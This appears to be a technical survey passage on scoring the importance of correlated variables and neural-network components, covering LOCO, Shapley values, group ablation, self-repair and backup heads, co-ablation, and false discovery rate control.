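$$\phi_{l} = \sum_j \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-j})\,\Big(\frac{\partial S_l}{\partial z_j}\Big)^2\Big].$$

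For jointly normal covariates the map is linear. In the example with correlation 0.9, it gives $X_1 = 0.847 Z_1 + 0.531 Z_2$ and $X_2 = 0.531 Z_1 + 0.847 Z_2$. The squares of these weights are 0.718 and 0.282, which add up to 1. If both coefficients are 1, the best prediction is $1.378(Z_1 + Z_2)$. Each new coordinate then scores 1.9, and so does each original covariate, so the two covariates' scores add up to the full 3.8.

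If the coefficient of $X_2$ is 0, the new coordinates have scores of 0.718 and 0.282. $X_1$ then gets $0.718^2 + 0.282^2 = 0.595$, and $X_2$ gets $2 \times 0.718 \times 0.282 = 0.405$, although the best predictor doesn't use $X_2$. Du and colleagues intend this result because they want the score to show which measurements carry the predictive signal. They warn against using it to choose a minimal set of variables.

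One test of disentangled importance used 2,000 simulated observations of ten covariates, where $Y$ is $5X_1$ plus noise and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. The method gave $X_1$ at least 16 of the 25 units of explained variance and gave $X_2$ some of the rest, as Shapley values did. Decorrelated LOCO also scored $X_1$ highly but gave $X_2$ almost nothing. In a study of HIV's resistance to an antibody, with 611 samples, 30 of the 832 features were significant after correction for multiple testing. The most important groups of features described the antibody's binding site and the sugars attached near it.

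The scores depend on the map. When two covariates are exact copies with coefficients of 1, Du and colleagues use one coordinate for the shared value and another for pure noise. Each copy then scores 4, the entire explained variance. Under the linear map above, each score approaches 2 as the correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues accept that a different map defines a different estimand and ask researchers to report which map they used.

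### Scoring correlated variables as a group

A simpler remedy is to drop a whole set $S$ of correlated variables at once:

$$\psi_{\text{LOCO}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-S}(X_{-S}))^2\big].$$

For the two covariates with coefficients of 1, the group score is 3.8. It measures what the pair contributes together but doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them. Adding, averaging or taking the larger of the two single scores would not give 3.8, because each is only 0.19.

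Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, extend conditional permutation to groups. They shuffle the residuals of all the variables in a group $J$ together:

$$\tilde X_J = \mathbb{E}[X_J \mid X_{-J}] + \big(X_J - \mathbb{E}[X_J \mid X_{-J}]\big)^{\pi},$$

where $X_{-J}$ stands for the variables outside the group and $\pi$ is the shuffle. Because the group moves together, its members no longer hide one another's importance, but information that the group shares with outside variables still earns no credit.

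Their main simulation had 1,000 cases and 50 variables in ten groups of five. The correlation was 0.8 within groups and between 0 and 0.8 across them, and one variable in each of five groups affected the outcome. With a neural network, group conditional permutation kept false positives at the intended 5 per cent at every correlation level. Marginal permutation of whole groups exceeded that rate when the groups were strongly correlated. Conditional permutation with a random forest did better than marginal permutation but also failed to hold the 5 per cent rate at high correlations. The forest fitted the data less well than the network, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 compared with 0.95.

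A larger simulation had 1,000 cases and 1,000 variables in ten groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.8 everywhere. Chamma and colleagues added a first layer to the network that compresses each group into a short linear summary. With this layer, the network took roughly half the computing time and detected the important groups about as well as without it.

They also predicted the age of 8,357 UK Biobank participants from groups of brain measurements and social variables. Lifestyle and education were among the most significant groups even with the brain data included. A model refitted without the non-significant groups had an $R^2$ of 0.8 and an average error of 2.9 years, not visibly worse than the full model. This supports the selection only for prediction, since nobody knows which groups truly matter.

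### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For covariates, let $v(S)$ be the variance explained by the best predictor that uses only the variables in $S$. With $d$ variables, the Shapley value of variable $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{1}{d}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The Shapley value of variable $j$ is the average gain from adding $j$ when the variables enter the model one at a time in a random order. Each gain is a LOCO score in a smaller model, so the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores.

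Two covariates can be added in only two orders. If both coefficients are 1, $X_1$ alone explains $(1 + 0.9)^2 = 3.61$, and it explains another 0.19 when added after $X_2$. Its Shapley value is $(3.61 + 0.19)/2 = 1.9$, and by symmetry $X_2$ gets the other 1.9. If the coefficient of $X_2$ is 0, then $X_2$ alone explains $0.9^2 = 0.81$ but adds nothing after $X_1$. Its Shapley value is $0.81/2 = 0.405$, and $X_1$ gets 0.595. Disentangled importance gives the same values, and a little algebra shows that the two methods always agree for two standardised normal covariates in a linear model.

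People usually defend Shapley values as the only scores that satisfy four conditions: they add up to the total, are equal for variables that contribute equally to every subset, are zero for a variable that contributes to none, and add across games. de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, argue that LOCO uses only $d$ of the $2^d$ subsets and so misses the value of a collinear group. Their method fits models to random subsets of the variables, removes each variable in turn and refits, and averages the losses over the best-performing quarter of the models. On simulated data with strong collinearity among several variables, the angle between LOCO's scores and the correct ones was 0.62, the largest of five methods, compared with 0.28 for theirs. Their scores were also more consistent on average across split halves of four real data sets.

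Restricting the average to strong models prevents an unused variable from receiving credit, given enough data. But it can also undo the sharing of credit between correlated variables. In the linear example with both coefficients equal to 1, only the model with both covariates reaches the lowest possible error. If the average includes only that model, each covariate gets 0.19 again.

Verdinelli and Wasserman question the four conditions themselves. Most subsets make poor models, and they see no reason why a variable's performance in those should count. Nor do they see why importance should add up to a total when variables interact. A LOCO score is a rise in prediction error, whereas a Shapley value of 7.2 has no such plain meaning. Correlation also still distorts the result. If $d$ covariates are identical and only one has a nonzero coefficient $\beta$, each gets $\beta^2/d$, which is close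 to zero when $d$ is large. Conversely, if nine of ten identical covariates have a coefficient of 1 and the tenth has 0, the total is 81 and the unused covariate gets 8.1. (Verdinelli and Wasserman print a larger value for this case, which omits the division by $d$.)

Another objection is that Shapley values take a lot of computation. Accurate estimates require a number of submodels proportional to the sample size, which can mean thousands of refits. Verdinelli and Wasserman do not recommend Shapley values for general use, but they say the method may suit computer experiments, where the user controls the distribution of the inputs.

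### Breaking dependence between components

A researcher with a network's weights is close to that position. If two components always have equal values, data alone cannot distinguish $X_1 + X_2$ from $2X_1$. With the weights, the researcher can set the components to different values and run the network, so decorrelated importance is always computable. Resample ablation already does nearly this, since it draws a component's value independently of the others.

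But this also removes the warning that Verdinelli and Wasserman valued. For covariates, an infinitely long interval shows that the score depends on combinations nobody has observed. A network returns an output for any combination, so with enough prompts the score has a narrow interval even if none of the combinations could occur naturally. The researcher has to check separately whether they could.

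Disentangled importance would require new coordinates for the activations, and no one seems to have tried it on network components. A related experiment by Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, suggests a difficulty. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active autoencoder latents at one layer and token position, kept or removed 384 random subsets of them, and recorded the model's behaviour. They then measured how much of the variation in behaviour a sum of single-latent effects did not explain.

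Ma and colleagues repeated this after randomly rotating the 16 contributions, which mixes them but leaves their total and the space they span unchanged. Simple sums failed more often after the rotation in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject–verb agreement in the language model Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share rose from 2.2 to 12.0 per cent. This shows that new coordinates can interact more than the old ones, which would make their separate scores less informative. It does not test disentangled importance, because they did not choose the rotations to make the coordinates independent.

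### Ablating components in groups

Group ablation needs no new theory, because a researcher can ablate any set of components in one run. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports joint ablations of latents selected for their role in a task. On the logical reasoning task PrOntoQA, ablating 78 selected latents reduced accuracy to 71.3 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent after ablating random latents. Ablating the selected sets lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder type.

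Ablating components together can have a smaller or larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes ablations in a model trained on gene activity in cells. For 20 pairs of latents from the same biological pathway, the median joint effect was 0.74 of the sum, and no pair's joint effect exceeded its sum. The paper calls this redundancy and extends the test to eight triplets, ablating all seven combinations of latents in each.

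However, a ratio below 1 does not show that one latent can replace the other. If the output needs both components, removing either one destroys the whole effect, and so does removing both, so the ratio is 0.5. If either component is enough alone, removing one has no effect but removing both does, so the ratio is infinite. Backup heads in a language model are closer to the second case.

### Shapley values for components

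To compute Shapley values for components, a researcher lets $v(S)$ be the network's performance when every component outside $S$ is ablated. The weights stay fixed, so evaluating each subset requires forward runs but no refitting. Keeping them fixed also removes the credit that refitting can give to unused variables. If a component has no effect on the output in any subset, its Shapley value is exactly zero, however strongly it correlates with components that do have one.

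The table compares the scores in the linear example with correlation 0.9. The score in the last row keeps the function fixed and replaces missing covariates with their means, as mean ablation does with components.

| Score | Coefficients 1 and 1 | Coefficients 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.19 and 0.19 | 0.19 and 0 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Group LOCO | 3.8 for the pair | 1 for the pair |
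| Disentangled importance | 1.9 and 1.9 | 0.595 and 0.405 |
| Shapley, refitted | 1.9 and 1.9 | 0.595 and 0.405 |
| Shapley, frozen function | 1.9 and 1.9 | 1 and 0 |

The frozen version also gives duplicates sensible scores. In the earlier network that outputs the average of two identical components, each has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12$, twice its single-ablation score of $\tfrac14$. With ten identical components, each has a Shapley value of $\tfrac1{10}$ and a single-ablation score of $\tfrac1{100}$.

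*Neuron Shapley* (2020) applied Shapley values to individual neurons, using an adaptive sampling algorithm to reduce computation. It used the scores to find neurons responsible for predictions biased against minorities and neurons vulnerable to attack. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues extended the approach to larger units and to outputs with many dimensions, such as the pixels of an image. They remove the units one by one in random orders, then average the change caused by removing each unit across those orders.

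Their smallest networks classified handwritten digits with a hidden layer of 200 neurons. When training penalised large weights, removing the 40 neurons with the highest scores reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 did not reduce it. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at about 50 per cent, because the computation was spread across more neurons.

The largest model was Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight blocks called experts, two of which process any given token. Dixit and colleagues scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities, and tested the arithmetic scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model solved about 65 per cent of the time. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14 per cent, and removing just one high-scoring expert reduced it by a similar amount. Removing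 the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. These tests show that the ranking is useful, but Dixit and colleagues did not compare it with a ranking from single ablations, which would have taken much less compute.

The Mixtral analysis used 1,000 orderings and took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor, even with the weights compressed to 4 bits. With up to 256 removals per ordering, it required evaluating about 256,000 versions of the network, at roughly three seconds each. Using the same number of orderings for 10,000 latents would require evaluating ten million versions.

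Shapley values can be calculated exactly when there are few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the effect of one attention head among three players, which are its queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies. Three players have only eight subsets, and the players outside a subset take their activations from a corrupted prompt.

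For larger sets, researchers can ignore interactions among three or more components. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a pairwise approximation to score all 704 heads of the small language model TinyLlama on 500 maths problems. The most important heads were mostly in layers 8 to 16 of 22. Whether pairs are enough depends on the setting. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, single-latent effects ranked unseen subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and adding pairs raised it to 0.996. Pairs captured less when they combined latents to steer a model on a harder set of questions, where the correlation was 0.587 with single effects and 0.779 with pairs.

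A Shapley value also doesn't show how components depend on each other. Suppose one network needs both of its two components to answer correctly, while in another network either component is enough. All four components get a value of $\tfrac12$. Single ablation separates the two cases, because removing one component lowers accuracy by 1 in the first network and by 0 in the second. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual scores cannot show such dependence and suggest analysing pairs as well.

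### How to choose the groups

Chamma and colleagues distinguish groups based on prior knowledge from groups found by clustering the data. Known groups are easier to interpret, but they help little if the important variables are scattered across all of them. Clusters follow the correlations but may mix unrelated variables. In a neural network, the corresponding groups would be classes of attention heads with a known function and clusters of components with correlated activations. Correlated activations are a weak basis for grouping, since two components can carry the same information without the network using both.

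Dixit and colleagues instead grouped filters by their effect on the output. They scored 1,987 filters in an image generator by their contribution to every pixel of 32 generated faces, then clustered filters with correlated contributions. Removing one cluster changed brown hair to blond, and removing another closed the mouth of a face that had been smiling with visible teeth. Clustering this way requires the contribution scores first, and those take a lot of computation.

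Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one variable, repeatedly adding the variable most correlated with the group, recomputing LOCO each time, and plotting the score against the group's size. A sharp rise when a variable joins suggests that its correlation with the others had been masking their importance. The population score can never fall as the group grows, so a high score for a large group means little unless other groups of that size score lower. Ablation scores, by contrast, can fall as the group grows, since removing a harmful component can improve performance.

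Testing every group is rarely feasible. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triplets, and some of these will look important by chance. If a researcher picks the group whose removal does the most damage, its score on the prompts used to pick it will be too high, so a fair estimate needs new prompts.

Grouping can also change the Shapley values of components outside the group. Suppose that any one of three components is enough for the network to give the right answer. Scored separately, each gets $\tfrac13$. If the researcher treats two of them as one unit, that unit gets $\tfrac12$ and the remaining component's score rises from $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac12$, although the network is the same.

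## Components that compensate when another is removed

Correlation, which statisticians often use to group covariates, is a poor guide to grouping network components, because two components with identical values can have quite different roles. The network may add them together, need both, or need only one. A component's value can also change when a researcher ablates another component, whereas removing a column from a data table leaves the other columns unchanged.

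### Five relations between two components

Toy networks with two components, A and B, illustrate the differences. Each network takes an input $u$, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The components have values $a$ and $b$, and in every network the output $y$ is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt.

- Sum: $a = b = u$ and $y = a + b$.
- AND: $a = b = u$ and $y = 2ab$, so the network needs both.
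- OR: $a = b = u$ and $y = 2\max(a, b)$, so either is enough.
- Backup: $a = u$, $b = u(1 - a)$ and $y = 2(a + b)$. B is silent unless A fails.
- Counterweight: $a = 4u$, $b = -a/2$ and $y = a + b$. B always cancels half of what A contributes.

The table shows how far the output falls when a researcher puts counterfactual values into the clean run (noising), and how far it rises when they put clean values into the counterfactual run (denoising).

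| Network | Noise A | Noise B | Denoise A | Denoise B | Noise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Counterweight | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

In the first three networks, the two components have a correlation of 1, so no analysis of their values could tell these networks apart, but interventions can. Noising detects both components of the AND network and neither component of the OR network, while denoising does the reverse. *Conditional Co-Ablation* credits Chen and colleagues (2025) with combining the two directions to recover OR-like paths that standard circuit discovery misses.

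Patching in either direction does not detect B in the backup network, because B's value is zero on both prompts and patching replaces a zero with a zero. A researcher can see what B does only by ablating A first. Ablating B then lowers the output by 2.

### The Hydra effect and the first measurements of self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup heads in the indirect object circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

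They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the change in the output when a researcher replaces the layer's value and holds every other layer at its original value. The total effect is the change in the output when later layers can recompute, as in an ordinary ablation. In the backup network above, A has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0. In the counterweight network, the direct effect is 4 and the total effect is 2.

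On 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though ablating a layer also disrupts later layers that use its output. When they ablated the attention heads of layer 18 on one prompt, the heads of layer 20 contributed more to the predicted token. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the predicted token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

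The mix of the two responses changed with depth. Compensation followed the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation there came from the MLP layers, so it was closer to a reduction in opposing effects than to other layers taking over the ablated layer's role.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define

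$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated, so the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism or simple rule was unlikely to explain self-repair, and they identified two contributors to it.

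One is the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to some $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$ rather than $-0.5$, so the self-repair is 0.29 even though no later component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

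The other contributor to this compensation is a small set of neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

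Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair prevents circuit discovery from working, since circuit discovery only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so most of them would still stand out even if self-repair reduced their measured scores to a fraction of the true values. This argument does not apply to backup components, which can score zero in the intact model.

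### Conditional co-ablation

In July 2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposed a score for finding backups. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$ of components and measures how much each other component's ablation effect grows once $S$ is gone. Write $z_M$ for the model's logits after ablating a set $M$, and $z_0$ for the intact logits. The effect of ablating component $u$ is

$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta z_{u \mid S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

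before and after the removal of $S$, respectively. The score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Shifting all logits equally doesn't count, since it leaves the predictions unchanged.

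With A as the primary set, B's score is positive in the OR and backup networks, where removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 2. The score is zero in the sum network and negative in the AND network, where B has no effect without A.

A short proof shows why scores from the intact model can fail. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the logits be

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1 - q)\,a_b\big]\,w,$$

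where $a_b$ is the activation of a backup $b$ and $w$ is a fixed direction. Another component $n$ has the same activation, 1, but has no influence on the output. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating either component changes nothing, and the output's derivative with respect to each is zero. Any score computed from a component's activation, derivative and single-ablation effect must therefore rate $b$ and $n$ equally. Once $q = 0$, ablating $b$ removes $w$, while ablating $n$ still changes nothing.

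The proof shows only that such networks exist, and it does not cover every measurement that leaves the primary set in place. For values of 0 and 1, the bracket is an OR of $q$ and $a_b$, so if a counterfactual prompt set both to zero, denoising $b$ would reveal its effect.

A second result relates the score to interactions between components. For two components, the interaction is what their joint effect adds to the single effects:

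$$I_{\{u,s\}} = \delta z_{\{u,s\}} - \delta z_u - \delta z_s.$$

In the toy networks it is 0 for the sum, −2 for AND and 2 for OR. The interaction of a larger set is the part of its joint effect that remains after subtracting the single effects and the interactions of all its smaller subsets. The change in a component's effect is then exactly

$$\delta z_{u \mid S} - \delta z_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}.$$

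If $S$ has three members, the sum contains three pairwise interactions, three three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. The method measures their total without estimating any of them separately, but positive and negative terms can cancel.

### How well co-ablation recovers the known backups

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged 2.57. Ablating the three name mover heads lowered it by only 0.28, although they directly contributed 2.52. The direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, so about half of the compensation came from heads not known to be backups. Ablating the name movers and known backups together lowered the difference by 1.30, almost twice the total of 0.67 from ablating each of the eleven heads alone.

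Ranking heads by the co-ablation score identified the backups with an AUC of 0.941. The best score that estimates each head's effect in the intact model, a gradient-based method, reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after the removal gave 0.758, so most of the improvement over the gradient-based method comes from subtracting each head's effect before the removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also applied this subtraction to a gradient-based score, which then reached 0.938. Using only pairwise interactions gave 0.927, which suggests that higher-order interactions matter little for this circuit.

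The co-ablation ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in how much removing them harmed the model, how much it changed the logits, and depth. With these as the primary set, the AUC on two new sets of prompts averaged 0.40, compared with 0.94 for the name movers.

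Two other results in the paper make the advantage look smaller. A simple correlation score, which compares the size of each head's output with that of the name movers, reached an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation. Part of that success comes from depth, since all the backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, the correlation score fell to 0.776 and co-ablation only to 0.909. The AUC is also high despite errors at the top of the ranking, where only four of the first eight heads were known backups.

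Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve tests on four kinds of primary set, the score's rank correlation with a direct measure of each head's repair averaged only 0.12. On eight other models, removing the heads that co-ablation selected did on average 6.70 times as much additional damage as removing random heads, but the average for heads selected by the intact-model gradient method was 6.86 times.

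Some behaviours may have no backup components. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models choose between a living agent and an inanimate cause when completing prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges of the circuit removed over 90 per cent of each model's preference. They then deleted the circuit and searched again in what remained, but found no strong replacement.

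### Compensation as a fixed coefficient

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that compensation is not a reaction to damage. Their dose $\lambda$ runs from $+1$ (a component's normal value) through 0 (neutral) to $-1$ (its value on the paired prompt). An ordinary ablation compares the model at only two doses, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on at some point or responds in proportion to the change in dose throughout.

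To find out, they varied the dose in four language models that judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons account for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to a series of doses. At each dose they measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later unit $r$, which is how far the verdict weakens when the unit takes the value it would have on the paired prompt. They propose the affine law

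$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda \qquad \text{for } |\lambda| \le 1,$$

with a separate intercept $\text{own}_r$ for true and false statements but the same slope $\gamma_r$. If the slope is negative, they call the unit a counterweight, and if it is positive, a relay.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an intercept of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. Its contribution is −1.06 in the intact model and −0.33 when the core is neutral. A researcher who compared only these two contributions would see a rise of 0.73 and might conclude that the neuron had compensated, when it had only opposed the verdict less strongly.

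Of the 81 later units tested, 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. A unit counts as following the law if its slope differs significantly from zero, which does not test whether the response is linear. A better test is how well lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predict the contributions at $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Their out-of-sample $R^2$ was 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would do fairly well, and a quadratic through the same three points had about one sixth of the line's squared error. The line therefore approximates a slightly curved response well, but it fails beyond $\lambda = -1$, where the response levels off.

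Ahmad and colleagues also found that a unit's coupling to the core tends to be stronger when its input weights align with what the core writes, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This correlation supports the view that the coupling exists before any ablation. However, the alignment predicts the unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the coupling, and it does not indicate the sign of the slope.

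The evidence comes mostly from one kind of judgement at one token position, and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. To test the law outside this setting, the paper applied it to ten late heads of the indirect object circuit. Seven followed it, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.886, belonged to a head already known to push the output away from the right name, and the next steepest was −0.127. One of the other three heads had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers also controlled the head with the steepest slope.

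### Where the two accounts conflict

The two accounts are mathematically compatible. On the clean prompt of the backup network, a dose $\lambda$ sets $a$ to $(1 + \lambda)/2$, so $b$ is $(1 - \lambda)/2$ and B contributes $1 - \lambda$. This contribution is exactly affine in $\lambda$, with an intercept of 1 and a slope of −1, even though B contributes nothing in the intact model. The network in the non-identifiability proof also responds linearly to $q$. A linear response therefore can't show whether a component was active or silent before the ablation, and a negative slope doesn't mean that the component opposed the right answer.

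The accounts disagree about when compensation starts. A fixed coefficient should produce compensation in proportion to even a small reduction in the primary components, whereas a switch should produce none until those components have largely failed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also scaled the name movers down in steps of a quarter, and the average loss from ablating a known backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These nearly equal increases favour the fixed-coefficient account of Ahmad and colleagues, although an average over eight heads could conceal switches that turn on at different points.

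The two papers also differ over L10H6, the seventh head in layer 10. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012 with a standard error of 0.007, which is not distinguishable from no response. But the first experiment deleted three name movers and measured the head's direct effect, while the second varied two of them and measured its total effect.

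To settle the matter, researchers would have to use the same primary set and measure of contribution, and plot each head's response separately over many small steps between the normal and neutral doses. A flat stretch followed by a jump would be evidence against a fixed coefficient. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation would refute their account in that setting. They have not ruled out such components in other settings.

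Which account a researcher adopts affects which components they find. Co-ablation is used to find components whose effects grow in size when another component is removed. In the counterweight network, ablating B changes the output by 2 while A is present and by 0 once A is gone, so B gets a negative score even though it accounts for all of the self-repair. A researcher using co-ablation alone would miss erasing neurons of this kind.

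### Redundancy in a single-cell model

Redundancy can also take forms other than compensation. In the single-cell model, ablating two latents from one pathway together had 0.74 times the effect expected from summing their single effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* reports ablations of sets of three, each tested on 200 cells. The ratio fell to 0.59 for the seven sets within one pathway and to 0.56 for one set that mixed two pathways. Of 5,000 effects on later latents, only 7 were larger than the sum of the single effects.

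The paper concludes that redundancy deepens as sets grow. A fall in the ratio is expected even without any new redundancy among three latents. If every pair has a ratio of $r$, its interaction is $(r - 1)$ times the sum of its two single effects. Three latents form three pairs, which include each latent twice, so pairwise overlap alone predicts a three-way ratio of

$$1 + 2(r - 1) = 2r - 1.$$

The pairwise ratio averaged 0.75 within the seven sets, which predicts a value of 0.50. The measured value was higher, at 0.59, so the overlap between pairs more than accounts for the fall.

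The paper also infers that the model has no logic gates that need several latents at once. But an AND gate also lowers the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects, to one half for two components and one third for three. The ratio could also be low because a later latent that has already fallen to zero cannot fall further. The measurements are evidence against redundancy like that in the indirect object circuit, where the joint effect of the name movers and backups was 1.9 times the sum.

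### Which remedy suits which relation

A sensible first step is to ablate two components separately and then together. In the sum network, the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects, so single ablation already gives the right scores. A conditional score, however, would be zero for both copies.

In the AND network, the scores from ablating each component alone add up to 4, although the output is only 2. Shapley values remove this double counting but do not distinguish AND from OR, so they should accompany the ablation scores instead of replacing them.

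A joint effect larger than the sum can come from an OR relation, a backup or a counterweight, and these need different treatment:

| Relation | What identifies it | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Noising either component does little, but denoising either one restores the output | One score for the group |
| Backup | The component matters only after the primary one is gone | Its ablation effect with the primary component removed, checked by ablating both |
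| Counterweight | Ablating the component improves the output while the other is present | Direct and total effects of the other component, reported separately |

The score for a backup component resembles LOCO applied to a model that already lacks the primary component. It is also one of the terms that a Shapley value averages. Measuring that one term takes little compute if the researcher already knows the primary set. Otherwise, they would have to sample many sets.

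Neither a group score nor a total effect shows how much a counterweight offsets another component. In the toy network, A contributes 4 and B cancels half of it, so the pair scores 2, and the total effect of A is also 2. Holding B at its normal value while ablating A recovers the 4. Shapley values also separate the two, with 3 for A and −1 for B.

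## Knockoffs and the control of false discoveries

Researchers usually want to use importance scores to list the components that matter. With thousands of candidates, some irrelevant ones score highly by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 autoencoder latents, 50 of which matter for a task, and accepts every latent that is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the test detects 80 per cent of the relevant latents, the list contains 40 of them and about 48 of the 950 irrelevant ones. More than half of the latents on the list are irrelevant, even though each irrelevant latent had only a 5 per cent chance of being included.

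### The false discovery rate

The share of wrong items on a list is its false discovery proportion (FDP). The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this share. If $\hat S$ is the set of selected items and $\mathcal{H}_0$ the set of irrelevant ones,

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FDP}], \qquad \mathrm{FDP} = \frac{|\hat S \cap \mathcal{H}_0|}{\max(|\hat S|, 1)}.$$

The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the whole study, so a method that keeps it at 10 per cent can still produce one list with no false discoveries and another in which 30 per cent of the entries are false.

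The stricter Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. In the example, the threshold would fall to 0.00005, and most weak effects would miss it. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that particle physicists still prefer this kind of guarantee because a search typically involves at most one signal, and they want to know whether it exists. By the same reasoning, a claim about a specific attention head needs the strict guarantee, while a known share of errors is acceptable when screening for promising latents.

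The standard way to control the FDR at level $q$ is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $qr/m$, and selects the items with the $r$ smallest p-values. The p-values of irrelevant items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so at most about $m \times qr/m = qr$ of them fall below the cutoff, which is a share $q$ of the $r$ selected items.

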